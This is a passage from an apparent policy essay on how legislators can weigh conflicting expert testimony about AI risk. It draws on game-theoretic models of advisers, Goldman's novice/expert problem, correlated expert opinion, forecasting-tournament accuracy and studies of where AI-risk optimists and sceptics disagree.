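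In laboratory experiments that Frechette (2017) presented, senders gave more information when their statements were verifiable, and receivers responded to it more. Legislators may be less careful when the missing evidence is one technical test among dozens. Milgrom and Roberts found that opposed parties can help a listener who doesn't know enough, or isn't suspicious enough, to notice missing evidence, because if one side hides a result, the other has good reason to reveal it.

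That works only if the other side has the result. AI companies hold most of the evidence about their unreleased models, and an outside critic can't produce a log that only the company has seen. This is a good argument for placing independent evaluators inside the companies, as Amodei's November plan would do, whatever one thinks of the rest of the plan.

### When a second adviser helps

The value of inviting another witness as a safeguard depends on that witness's slant. *A Model of Expertise* (Krishna and Morgan, 1999) adds a second adviser to the model of cheap talk. Both advisers know the truth and speak in public, one after the other.

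If both advisers want more than the facts support, the official gains nothing from the more slanted one. Krishna and Morgan give an example with slants of 1/40 and 1/9. The expected squared error is 0.0083 if the official listens only to the first adviser and 0.0332 if the official listens only to the second. If the official uses both, the lowest expected error is about 0.0247, three times the error from the first adviser alone, because the first adviser speaks less precisely when the second can push the decision further. If neither adviser had known about the other, the official could have combined their answers and reduced the error slightly, to 0.0081. So if two groups both want more spent on the same risk, it is better to question them separately or rely on the one with less at stake.

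Advisers biased in opposite directions are much more useful. In the earlier example, the advocate who wants to spend $10 million too much could be joined by a critic who wants to spend too little. The official hears the critic first and follows the critic's figure, unless the advocate replies with a figure at least $20 million higher, in which case the official follows the advocate's.

Suppose the right amount is $50 million and the critic says so. The advocate would like $60 million. Both $50 million and the lowest permitted reply, $70 million, are $10 million away from that, so the advocate might as well accept. If the critic instead says $45 million, the advocate can reply with $65 million, which is closer to $60 million. The critic then ends up with a higher figure than if they had been honest, so they have no reason to understate.

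The official learns the exact amount whenever it is below $80 million. Above that, the advocate's reply would have to exceed $100 million, so the threat no longer works. The remaining expected error is about 2% of what it would be with the advocate alone. *A model of expertise* (2001), the published version, adds that a longer debate with rebuttals may reveal the exact amount in every case.

An official can ask the sceptic for a figure first, then ask the advocate whether it is wrong enough to need a substantially different one. The official should disregard a small objection. If one of the two is an extremist, which here means someone with a slant of at least 0.5, the more moderate adviser must speak second. If both are extremists, the official learns nothing. Krishna and Morgan call this the "Crossfire effect", after an American television programme that set a committed right-winger against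 a committed left-winger. A committee that picks the most alarmed and the most dismissive witnesses it can find will probably learn little.

These results depend heavily on the advisers being perfectly informed, and Krishna and Morgan accept that advisers with different information give an official another reason to hear several. The results also depend on the rules of the consultation. *A Delegation-Based Theory of Expertise* finds that when the decision-maker can commit to an "element of surprise", a second equally slanted expert can help and is preferable to an opposed one. Choosing moderate opponents is sensible advice, but it hasn't been proven right for every hearing.

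#### Why more witnesses can mean less evidence

So far the advisers have had their information from the start, but in reality somebody has to pay for a study. *Investment in concealable information by biased experts* (Kartik, Lee and Suen, 2017) shows that an official may do better with one biased expert than with several, even if the others are biased in the opposite direction.

Experts gather evidence in the hope of finding something favourable to show. If a lone expert doesn't look for favourable evidence that exists, the official stays sceptical and the expert loses the argument. When other experts are involved, their evidence will on average move the official towards the truth anyway, so each expert loses less by not looking. Each therefore does less work, and the official may end up with five weak studies instead of one good one.

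Their 2026 paper finds a similar problem with evidence that experts already have, but only when it is costly to disclose. A company might have to pay lawyers to redact a safety report, or worry that competitors will learn from it. The company may then keep the report to itself if other witnesses are likely to make its case. The additional witnesses can therefore leave the official worse off, even if they oppose the company.

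The result reverses when hiding evidence, rather than disclosing it, costs money. Kartik and colleagues cite the $70 million fine that an American regulator imposed on Honda in 2015 for failing to report hundreds of death and injury claims. A company hides bad results to seem better than it is. Other witnesses make this less likely to work, so adding one encourages the company to come forward. Before adding witnesses, a committee should therefore make evidence easier to submit, for example by accepting trade secrets in confidence, and more expensive to hide.

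### Hearings built on opposition

Courts routinely rely on opposed advocates. In "Advocates" (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole explain why an organisation might do the same even if nobody initially cared about the outcome. They ask how an employer should pay people to look for evidence when it can't see how hard they work and can reward them only according to the decision.

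Suppose an investigator can search for evidence for expanding a programme and for evidence for cutting it. Each search costs $10,000 and has a 40% chance of finding something. If both succeed, the findings cancel out and nothing changes. An investigator who earns a bonus for any change has a 40% chance of getting it after one search and a 48% chance after both. Because the second search adds only 8 percentage points, the bonus must be at least $125,000 to make it worthwhile, which brings the expected pay to $60,000. If two advocates each search for one side and are paid only if that side wins, each search adds 24 percentage points to that advocate's chance of winning. A bonus of about $42,000 is then enough, and the expected pay for both advocates together is $20,000. The single investigator would also be tempted to hide one finding when both searches succeeded, to earn the bonus.

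This is a reason to give someone the job of opposing a claim when nobody would otherwise have an interest in doing so. A committee that hears only from people worried about AI-made weapons could pay a competent analyst to make the best case that the danger is small. If every witness dismisses a risk, it should pay an analyst to make the best case that the risk is serious. As Kartik and colleagues note, Dewatripont and Tirole mostly study people who care about the decision only because someone pays them to. Advocates who already hold strong views need less encouragement to search for evidence, but paying them won't stop them from exaggerating.

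Arthur Kantrowitz, a physicist who ran an industrial research laboratory, wanted to bring this kind of opposition to scientific disputes. He proposed an institution for scientific judgment in 1967, and in 1976 a presidential advisory task force he led published a detailed plan for what people came to call the science court. The court would rule on disputed facts and leave elected officials to decide what to do about them.

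Under the plan, each side would write down the factual claims its case depended on. The other side would accept or challenge each one, and the accepted claims would stand. A mediator would try to reword the challenged claims so that both sides could accept them. Any claims still contested would go to a public hearing, where the two sides would cross-examine each other before a panel of scientists from neighbouring fields who had no stake in the dispute. The panel would then publish its view of the facts, including what remained uncertain, but would not recommend a policy.

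The full procedure never took place. It came closest in Minnesota in the late 1970s, when farmers were fighting a high-voltage power line across their land and the governor, Rudy Perpich, offered a science court on the line's health effects. The two sides couldn't agree on the court's terms. The farmers also cared about whether anyone needed the line and why it had to cross their farms, questions that a court confined to scientific facts would have left out. Kantrowitz later tried smaller versions at universities, including a debate on missile defence in the 1980s.

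The Minnesota dispute supported what critics had been saying. The physicist Barry Casper and the sociologist Dorothy Nelkin both doubted that anyone could separate the facts of such disputes from the politics. Choosing the question partly decides the answer, and a panel's verdict may seem to settle matters the panel never considered. Critics also objected that cross-examination rewards people who are good at winning arguments, and that a formal ruling could give weak evidence more authority than it deserves.

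These objections are serious for a court that would decide which AI risk is most urgent. A hearing on whether AI could escape human control within three years and a hearing on whether chatbots harm teenagers would each favour a different set of advocates before anyone spoke. The judges could also establish little on the first question, because much of the dispute is about events that haven't happened. They could establish more on a narrower question, such as what the agent in the UK evaluation did and what instructions it had.

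A committee could use the most useful part of the plan without a court. A week before a hearing, its staff could ask two opposed witnesses to list their factual claims and have each mark which of the other's claims they dispute. The committee could then spend the hearing on those claims. Even if the witnesses agreed on very little, this would save the time otherwise spent on undisputed facts. Forecasters who disagree about AI have tried a more cooperative version, known as adversarial collaboration.

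## Judging which experts to believe

Even a well-run hearing can leave a committee with two informed witnesses who contradict each other, as Hinton and LeCun do about superintelligence. Few legislators know enough about neural networks to find the mistake in either man's reasoning. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls such a person a novice, meaning someone who has no opinions in the field or too little confidence in them to choose between the experts. Unlike another scientist, a novice can't test an expert's claims against their own knowledge of the field.

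Goldman compares the novice to a juror who hears two eyewitnesses disagree about a crime. The juror didn't see it happen, but can find out whether each witness was there and how good their eyesight is. Five kinds of evidence might help a novice to check experts in a similar way:

1. the arguments the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
2. agreement from other experts
3. appraisals by people who can judge expertise, including credentials
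4. the experts' interests and biases
5. the experts' track records

In *No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, published in the philosophy journal *Erkenntnis*, Levy (2024) accepts that people use everything on this list but argues that using any item well takes expertise a novice lacks. His objection is stronger for some items than for others.

### Arguments, credentials and interests

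Goldman calls a statement esoteric if only experts can tell whether it is true, and exoteric if a novice can tell too. Claims about what the agent did in the UK safety evaluation are exoteric, but claims about what the incident implies about a takeover are mostly esoteric.

A novice can still observe how the experts respond to each other. If one expert answers every point and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows the subject better. Goldman calls this dialectical superiority, and warns that quick, smooth replies may only show practice. Levy expects a well-prepared debater to outshine an expert every time, unless the expert also debates well. An official can reduce this problem by holding the exchange in writing over a few weeks, so that speed and charm count for less, but a novice will still have trouble telling bad answers from good ones.

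Credentials mostly help to exclude people who know little about AI. A university awards a doctorate when its experts judge that someone has mastered the methods and basic facts they themselves accept. Credentials can't show whether to believe Hinton or LeCun, who shared the Turing Award. Levy finds that most lasting disputes have people with good credentials on both sides. Frederick Seitz, for example, a former president of the US National Academy of Sciences, became an ally of campaigns to spread doubt about settled science.

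An expert's credentials also apply only to that expert's field. Philosophers call it epistemic trespassing when experts use their own judgement to settle a question in somebody else's field. Levy's example is a specialist in how viruses evolve who decides whether lockdowns do more good than harm. Trespassing is almost unavoidable in AI risk, because a prediction about job loss requires economics and a prediction about biological weapons requires biology. An official can ask a witness which parts of a claim fall within the witness's field, and consult other experts on the rest.

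The word "expert" is also ambiguous. In Goldman's strong sense, experts hold many true beliefs about the main questions in their field, while in his weak sense they only need to know the evidence and what other researchers make of it. Hinton and LeCun are both experts on AI in the weak sense, but nobody can say which of them is an expert on superintelligence in the strong sense until we know whose views on it are correct.

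An expert's interests affect how much weight their testimony deserves, and Goldman thinks they are among the easier facts for a novice to find. He cites a 1999 review of research on new cancer drugs, in which 38% of studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A bias that a whole field shares is harder to notice. Researchers who compete with other fields for money may exaggerate the strength of their results, and any colleague an official consults may then confirm the exaggeration. This could happen among people who study AI safety or unfair algorithms, and among engineers who build the models.

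### What agreement adds

Officials often look at how many experts are on each side, but Goldman shows that the count can be worthless. Suppose an official thinks there is a 10% chance that a risk is real, and expert X is three times as likely to warn about it if it is real. X's warning raises the estimate to 25%. When expert Y gives the same warning, the official should calculate:

ratio for both warnings = X's ratio × (chance that Y agrees with X if the risk is real ÷ chance that Y agrees with X if it isn't)

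If Y believes whatever X believes, like the disciple of a guru, Y is 100% likely to agree with X whether or not the risk is real. The ratio of the two chances is 1, so the estimate stays at 25%. It also stays there if Y agrees with X only 80% of the time, as long as that figure is the same in both cases. Goldman calls such a person a non-discriminating reflector, and even a thousand of them agreeing with X would not change the estimate. But if Y would agree 80% of the time when the risk is real and 40% when it isn't, the estimate rises to 40%.

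Y can earn this extra weight by having separate evidence, such as another experiment, or by checking X's reasons for objections that X missed. A small group of experts who do this may deserve more trust than a large group who don't. Goldman would not side with creationists even if they outnumbered evolutionary scientists, because he thinks creationists rely more on their leaders' opinions.

The philosopher David Coady replied in 2006 that even people who follow an expert uncritically can provide evidence. Alves and Posselt, in *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas*, give the example of people who repeat a weather forecast. They know no meteorology, but they may know that this forecaster is usually right. Their agreement is then evidence about the forecaster's reliability, and so indirectly about the weather.

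An example with invented numbers shows how this works. Suppose the official thinks X is equally likely to be an expert or a charlatan. An expert would warn 90% of the time when the risk is real and 10% of the time when it isn't, while a charlatan would warn half the time in either case. If the official initially put the chance that the risk is real at 10%, X's warning raises it to about 21%. Now suppose Y has never studied the risk, but follows 90% of experts and only 30% of charlatans. Y's agreement with X raises the estimate further, to about 31%.

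This example is consistent with Goldman's proof. Y is good at choosing whom to follow, so Y is more likely to agree with X when X is right, and therefore isn't a non-discriminating reflector. But the example does show that followers can sometimes add evidence. No number of followers like Y could raise the estimate above 50%, the figure the official would reach after the same warning from a known expert. Followers are therefore most useful when the official knows little about the leader. The official would learn little about Hinton from more signatures, because he is already known to be a serious scientist.

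### How many experts an open letter is worth

Most experts are neither disciples nor fully independent. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, calculated how many independent sources would be as informative as a larger number of dependent ones, and found the answer was often remarkably low. Broomell and Budescu, in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*, give their formula:

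equivalent number of independent experts = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

Here n is the number of experts and ρ is the correlation between their errors. The correlation is 0 if knowing one expert's error doesn't help predict another's, and 1 if they all make the same error. If each expert's error has a variance of s², the average of m independent estimates has an error variance of s²/m, and the average of n correlated estimates has an error variance of s²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the formula.

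For 100 signatories with a correlation of 0.5, the sum is 100 / (1 + 99 × 0.5) = 100 / 50.5, or about two independent experts. Adding more names makes almost no difference:

| Correlation | 10 experts | 100 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.8 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The total can never exceed 1/ρ, however long the list.

Experts' opinions are often closely correlated because they have similar training and see the same data. Broomell and Budescu cite a study in which 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine estimated how many pages it would sell in a year. Their estimates had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine and 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling. But good experts also agree because they are right, so their opinions can be more correlated than their errors, and the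 formula uses the correlation between errors. Nobody can measure those errors for an AI catastrophe that hasn't happened, so 0.5 is a guess, though a believable one for researchers who read the same papers and discuss the same few incidents.

On this guess, the 1,386 employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* are also worth about two independent experts. Adding one expert whose errors were unrelated to theirs would raise the total to about three. An official should therefore care more about a list's variety than its length. *The MisAnthropic Statement* does well by this standard because it has an unusual mix of signatories, but it is evidence about only one company.

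The formula also assumes that each expert reports an estimate, whereas a signature shows only that someone was willing to support a text. The 2023 statement on extinction risk from AI, for example, gave no probability. A letter also leaves out everyone who declined to sign. A hundred signatures are stronger evidence of agreement if the organisers asked 120 people than if they asked 10,000.

Levy doubts that a novice can judge independence at all. Scientists have to rely on one another, and only insiders know how much reliance is normal in their field, so climate sceptics can easily dismiss a real consensus as groupthink. An official can still ask signatories what they have seen or tested themselves, because an employee who has watched a model misbehave has separate evidence that one who has only read about it lacks.

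### What track records show about AI forecasters

Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence, because anyone can eventually check many statements that only an expert can assess today. Few people can work out whether there will be a solar eclipse over Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone in the city that day can see whether it happens. Someone who keeps getting such predictions right probably has expertise, especially when there are too many possible answers for guessing to work often.

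The Forecasting Research Institute gave AI forecasters a test of this kind in 2022, when it ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament for 169 people. Some were experts on risks such as AI and nuclear war, and others were superforecasters, generalists with a measured record of accurate forecasts. The institute's September 2025 report, *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, covers the 38 of 172 questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

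Experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*. The best and worst groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a gap that could be due to chance. Experts and superforecasters both did far better than educated members of the public, whose average score would have put them at about the third percentile of participants.

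Both also underestimated AI progress. The table shows the probability each group gave in 2022 to what then happened.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on MATH, a set of competition problems | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Best score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 25% | 7.2% |
| Best score on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
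| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

The experts expected faster technical change than the superforecasters did in both AI and climate technology. This made them less wrong about AI but more wrong about climate technology, where both groups expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while superforecasters had expected $4.50 and experts $3.50. This is a reason to look at an expert's record on AI specifically, since someone with a good average record can still have a poor record on AI.

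Individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting that nothing would change and the other that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions concerned rare events that didn't happen. The median of all the forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than the individuals, and it may have beaten the no-change rule, but not the trend rule. An official who can't tell which forecaster is best will therefore probably do better by using a group's median than by picking one forecaster.

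Forecasters continued to underestimate AI progress after the tournament. In late 2025, a separate panel of experts predicted how well the best AI system would do on a set of hard programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* gives their median forecasts as 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. An OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. An official should expect the typical forecast of AI capabilities to be too low, at least until forecasters adjust.

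### From short-run accuracy to long-run risk

People who forecast the past three years accurately disagree about the rest of the century. The Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy with their estimates of various risks by 2100 and found correlations close to zero, none of them statistically significant. The most accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried than the others.

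This doesn't show that short-run skill is irrelevant to long-run risk. The tournament had 38 questions, only some of them about AI, so it couldn't separate good forecasters from lucky ones very well. The questions also mostly rewarded people who expected things to go on as before, and someone who is good at predicting that could still be bad at predicting a catastrophe, which would be a break with the past.

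A bad short-run forecast can undermine a particular argument about the long run. If an expert said in 2022 that loss of control was a distant worry because AI was progressing slowly, the pace of progress since then counts against that reason. It counts much less against an expert who expected rapid progress but thought people would keep control. An official can ask each expert how fast they expected AI to improve and whether their view of the danger depended on that expectation.

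More forecasts can be checked in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts 9%. The answer would help show whether people who are accurate over eight years hold different views on extinction, but it will come too late for anyone who must set priorities now.

Even perfect records can mislead if experts use them to decide whom to follow. In *Track Records*, Huang simulates scientists trying to work out how often a biased coin lands heads. In each round, they toss the coin once, see how well everyone has predicted past tosses, and give some weight to the opinions of those with the best records. Huang compares them with scientists who rank one another the same way but rely only on their own tosses. The scientists who listen to one another settle too early on the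 views of a few people. They end up less accurate than the other group, and their most influential members are less likely to be the best. An official who wants independent opinions should therefore collect each expert's forecast before showing them anyone else's.

### Weighting advisers by their mistakes

Track records can also determine how much weight each adviser gets. Computer scientists call methods for doing this "prediction with expert advice." In a simple version, every adviser starts with a weight of 1. For each yes-or-no question, the official follows the side with more total weight, then halves the weight of everyone who turns out to be wrong. After three mistakes an adviser has a weight of 1/8, so one adviser with no mistakes outweighs seven who have made three each.

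The method limits how badly the official can do:

official's mistakes ≤ 2.41 × (best adviser's mistakes + log₂ of the number of advisers)

Whenever the official is wrong, advisers with at least half the total weight were wrong too, so halving their weights removes at least a quarter of the total. If the official keeps making mistakes, the total shrinks quickly, but it can't fall below the weight of the best adviser, which limits the number of mistakes. With eight advisers, the best of whom makes two mistakes, the official will make at most 12 mistakes (2.41 × (2 + 3)), whether there are 50 questions or 5,000. The official needn't understand the subject, and the limit holds even if some advisers lie.

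But the method needs many questions with quick answers. It would work for forecasts of next year's losses from AI-assisted fraud or of how many safety incidents companies will report, but not for extinction, because nobody would be left to halve the weight of an adviser who had wrongly ruled it out. Even Christiano's three-year warning would be hard to score, because a 30% risk of takeover, for example, would still leave a 70% chance that it didn't happen.

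The method also counts every mistake equally, which is a problem when one decision matters more than the rest. An advocate could answer easy questions honestly for years, then use the weight this earns to mislead the official about the question the advocate cares about. A good record on fraud and benchmark scores is a reason to listen to someone's views on loss of control, but it isn't enough reason to accept them.

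### Making good experts easier to recognise

Levy thinks a novice who uses Goldman's list to settle a current dispute is making the same mistake as an expert who judges questions outside their own field. If that expert's judgement is unreliable, the novice's must be at least as unreliable. In practice, he argues, people use the list to extend trust they already have. Someone who trusts the major universities will trust the people they employ, and someone who trusts a group of dissenters will trust the experts the group recommends. Both are already checking credentials, so telling the second person to check more carefully won't help.

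This is persuasive for arguments and independence, but less so for track records. Anyone can compare what forecasters said in 2022 about the Mathematical Olympiad with what happened in 2025. Levy replies that a clear record usually ends a dispute, so lasting disputes are those where the record is unclear or contested. That fits AI fairly well. The Olympiad result settled whether AI could reach that standard in mathematics, but people still disagree about whether humans could control a much more capable system.

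Many of Levy's examples come from climate change and COVID, where novices can do well by trusting mainstream institutions. Officials worried about AI risk have no comparable consensus to trust, so his advice to "trust well", which he admits may not be very useful, is even less useful to them.

Levy's proposed remedy is more helpful. He wants to change the environment in which people look for experts so that the signs of trustworthiness match actual reliability. As societies grew and people moved around more, buyers could no longer rely on knowing the seller. Government regulation, traders' associations and stock exchanges gave strangers better grounds to trust one another. Levy wants something similar for knowledge, such as helping reliable news sources reach more people and having institutions that people already trust endorse well-tested claims.

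An ordinary novice can't set up such arrangements, but legislators and funders can. A foundation could pay for a public record of dated forecasts by everyone who testifies about AI. A legislature could require each witness to state which claims rest on their own research. Levy warns that arrangements like these could give governments or companies power they would be tempted to abuse. A committee that kept the record itself could choose questions that favoured its preferred experts, so a body with no say in who testifies should keep it instead.

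## Finding out what the experts disagree about

An official who can't tell which expert is right can still find out why the experts disagree. This is usually easier because the experts can help explain the disagreement, and the reason for it affects what the official should do next. For example, a committee will gain little by paying for a study if its witnesses already agree on the facts but want different things.

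In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) sort the premises of arguments into five kinds. The table illustrates these with invented claims about AI companions, chatbots that people use as friends or partners.

| Kind of premise | Example | What helps when experts disagree about it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | A third of teenagers have used an AI companion | Collecting or checking data |
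| Forecast | Most teenagers will use one by 2030 | Setting a date and revising estimates as evidence arrives |
| Cause | Companions make lonely teenagers lonelier | Research that could prove one side wrong |
| Definition | Talking to a chatbot is not a relationship | Agreeing on the word, or restating the claim without it |
| Value | Human company is better, even for someone who is happier with a chatbot | Debate, bargaining and compromise |

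Officials have no reason to defer to technical experts about values. A computer scientist knows more than a legislator about how a chatbot works, but has no special authority on how much a lonely person's comfort is worth.

### What divides guests on a podcast

Koçak and colleagues looked for these kinds of disagreement in 491 episodes of the Lex Fridman Podcast, released between April 2018 and March 2026. The podcast includes long interviews with many prominent AI researchers and executives. Two language models, from DeepSeek and Anthropic, separately summarised what each guest had said about AI's effects on people and society, and a third, OpenAI's GPT-4.1, combined the summaries. The models then divided the work in the same way to break each summary into conclusions and premises, label the premises by kind, and add any unstated premises the argument needed.

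Of 1,943 conclusions about AI risk, about three quarters relied on at least one unstated premise. Guests stated more than 90% of their facts and forecasts, but left about 40% of their definitions and value judgements unstated. An official will therefore often have to ask witnesses about their definitions and values, because witnesses may think them too obvious to mention.

The models next paired every optimistic conclusion with every pessimistic one in each of three debates: whether AI threatens humanity's existence, how it will affect jobs, and how it will affect human relationships. They classified a pair as contradictory only if one person could not consistently hold both conclusions. By this test, 82% of the pairs on existential risk were contradictory, compared with 37% on jobs and 26% on relationships. On jobs and relationships, then, an optimist and a pessimist can usually both be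 right. For example, AI might create more jobs than it destroys and still ruin particular towns.

For each contradictory pair, the models identified the premises that conflicted. They also separated root disagreements from those that would disappear if the two sides settled a root. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, who thinks nobody can guarantee permanent control of a superintelligence, disagreed on seven points, but only three were roots:

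- whether AI will improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up
- whether well-behaved AI systems could stop rogue ones before the damage became permanent
- whether people's past success in developing countermeasures to new technology tells us anything about a disaster that allows no second chance

Both men regard human extinction as unacceptable, so a hearing on how bad extinction would be would waste their time.

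The next table shows how often each kind of premise was the root of a disagreement. The figures in brackets show each kind's share of all the premises in the paired arguments, which is how often it would be the root if every kind were equally contentious.

| Kind of premise | Existential risk | Jobs | Relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cause | 40% (29%) | 38% (29%) | 42% (24%) |
| Forecast | 26% (11%) | 48% (19%) | 11% (12%) |
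| Fact | 19% (39%) | 8% (34%) | 7% (34%) |
| Value | 11% (17%) | 7% (16%) | 33% (26%) |

The 33% for values in the relationships debate counts all disagreements, not only roots.

Facts made up more than a third of the premises in each debate but caused far less than a third of the disagreements. In the debates about existential risk and jobs, people mostly disagreed about what will happen and what causes what. Optimists about jobs, for instance, often argued that new technology has always created work to replace what it destroyed. Some pessimists replied that this pattern will end because AI can do mental work too.

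Values and definitions seem to matter more in the debate on relationships, though neither difference is statistically significant, with only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions. For example, Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion company Replika, argued that conversations with AI can reduce loneliness. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman did not dispute the measurements but considered real human interaction preferable, so another study of loneliness would be unlikely to narrow their disagreement.

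A single debate can also contain several kinds of disagreement. Sam Altman and the investor Ray Dalio both expect AI to eliminate jobs, but they disagree about whether the gains will be widely shared and whether displaced workers will recover without government help. Economists can study those questions. Altman and Dalio also disagree about whether a change that benefits people on average calls for urgent action to help those it harms, which is a question for legislators.

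#### How far to trust the podcast results

The guests don't represent the people who lobby a legislature well. The podcast favours scientific and technical arguments, so values may cause less disagreement there than they would among parents, trade unions and civil rights groups. Koçak and colleagues also compared the views of people who had never spoken to each other, and a conversation might have cleared up some disagreements or revealed new ones.

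Two doctoral students checked 200 of the extracted arguments. They found nothing invented and accepted 196 without reservation. But they worked from summaries that language models had written, so they could not have noticed a mistake in the summaries. They also did not check the later step, in which the models decided which arguments conflicted and why.

Some of those decisions are debatable. The models classed the disagreement about past countermeasures as factual, although no amount of data about earlier technologies can show whether they are a good guide to AI. They also classed two other views as contradictory: the economist Paul Krugman's view that automation is no different in kind from past changes, and the computer scientist Andrew Ng's view that talk of controlling superintelligence distracts from problems such as job loss. Yet they found no conflicting premises, since Krugman's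 argument was about how fast jobs are disappearing and Ng's was about which problem deserves attention. Only about 1% of the contradictory pairs had no conflicting premises recorded, but a committee could easily make the same mistake when one witness says that a risk is exaggerated and another says that it is urgent.

### What happened when the two sides talked

The Forecasting Research Institute tried to find the source of the disagreement through an adversarial collaboration, in which opponents work together to work out why they disagree and what evidence would change their minds. The project ran for eight weeks in April and May 2023. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues describe it in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, and a journal version appeared in 2025.

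The 22 participants were split equally into a sceptical group and a concerned group. The sceptics were nine superforecasters and two experts who had put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 below 1%. The concerned participants were AI safety researchers and other researchers familiar with AI, whom the organisers expected to give a figure above 10%. All 22 estimated the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, defined as extinction or a collapse that kept either the human population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years.

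Participants read background material, argued on an online forum and made forecasts. Every two weeks, each participant also had a call with someone from the other group, and the two had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

The concerned group's median estimate fell from 25% to 20%, while the sceptics' rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The discussions explained little of even this small convergence. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates, and three of them cited the policy response to AI risk. GPT-4 had just come out, and governments and the public were starting to pay attention.

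Other projects have found similar stubbornness. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, report that neither side changed the other's views much during four months of discussion in the institute's 2022 tournament. Adversarial collaborations on other subjects also produce few clear conversions. *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries* reports that about 34% of participating scholars said beliefs had changed, 24% said they hadn't, and 41% said it was complicated.

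#### Four explanations for the gap

Rosenberg and colleagues considered whether the groups misunderstood each other, expected different things by 2030, expected different things in the longer term, or had different worldviews.

The researchers found moderate evidence that the two groups understood each other, because each could summarise the other's main arguments well. However, a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project pointed out that the sceptics had left out the concerned group's argument that many things must go right for humanity to survive. The sceptics argued the reverse, that many things must go wrong for humanity to die out, so each side was asking the other to prove that an unlikely series of events would happen.

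This fits the explanation about general views of the world. The sceptics started by assuming that the world usually changes slowly, and they distrusted theoretical arguments with many steps. The concerned group started from the observation that the arrival of a more intelligent species has often driven less intelligent ones to extinction. Another commenter suggested that the concerned group might not especially like long arguments and needed them only because it was predicting a break with the past. The study can't settle this because it didn't test how the same people argue about other subjects.

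Long-term expectations explained more of the disagreement. Both groups thought AI would probably exceed human cognitive performance in more than 95% of economically relevant areas by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% for the sceptics and 88% for the concerned group. But when asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the median sceptic said 2450 and the median concerned participant said 2045.

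The groups' answers were also closer when Rosenberg and colleagues asked about a wider set of bad outcomes over a thousand years. These included extinction, the loss of half the human population, and average human well-being falling below 4 out of 10.

| Period | Concerned group | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time before 3023 | 40% | 30% |

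Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up exactly.

Much of the disagreement is therefore about timing, which claims of urgency depend on. The table also shows that someone who puts the chance of existential catastrophe at 0.12% may still see a substantial chance of serious harm this century. An official who hears only the 0.12% figure could easily, and wrongly, think the sceptics see nothing to worry about.

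The organisers chose the participants because they disagreed, so the gap between them doesn't show how widely experts differ in general. Open Philanthropy, which funds work on AI risk, paid for the project, and its staff recommended many of the concerned participants. That may have influenced who represented the concerned side, but it doesn't obviously explain why neither side persuaded the other.

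### How to score a crux

The participants looked for cruxes to test whether different expectations for 2030 explained the gap. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view of the main issue. A good crux has a reasonable chance of going either way and a large effect on the person's estimate. For example, an AI system killing a million people would alarm almost anyone, but a sceptic who thinks this has almost no chance of happening by 2030 expects to learn little from waiting to see.

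A person's estimates before and after the answer have to fit together:

present estimate = q × estimate if the event happens + (1 − q) × estimate if it doesn't

Here q is the person's probability that the event will happen. Suppose a sceptic puts the chance of catastrophe at 0.1%. She thinks there is a 10% chance that AI will show some dangerous ability by 2030, and would raise her estimate to 0.6% if it did. That possibility contributes 10% × 0.6% = 0.06% to her present estimate, which leaves 0.04% for the other 90%. Her estimate if the event doesn't happen must therefore be 0.04% ÷ 90%, or about 0.04%.

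If the event would make her more worried, she must become less worried if it doesn't happen. The formula also limits how much the event can raise her estimate. If she said it would raise her estimate to 5%, the cases where it happens would alone contribute 10% × 5% = 0.5%, five times her present total of 0.1%. She would have to change at least one of the three numbers. An official can use a pocket calculator to check any expert's estimates this way.

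The score for a crux, called its value of information, is the amount of uncertainty that the answer would remove on average:

value of information = present uncertainty − average uncertainty after the answer

For an estimate p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p), which is 1 for a coin toss and 0 when someone is certain. At 0.1%, the sceptic's uncertainty is 0.0114 bits. It would rise to 0.0529 if the answer moved her estimate to 0.6% and fall to 0.0056 if it moved her estimate to 0.04%, so her average uncertainty after the answer is 10% × 0.0529 + 90% × 0.0056 = 0.0103 bits. On average, the crux removes 0.0011 bits. This is small only because she had little uncertainty to start with, and it is about 9.5% of that uncertainty.

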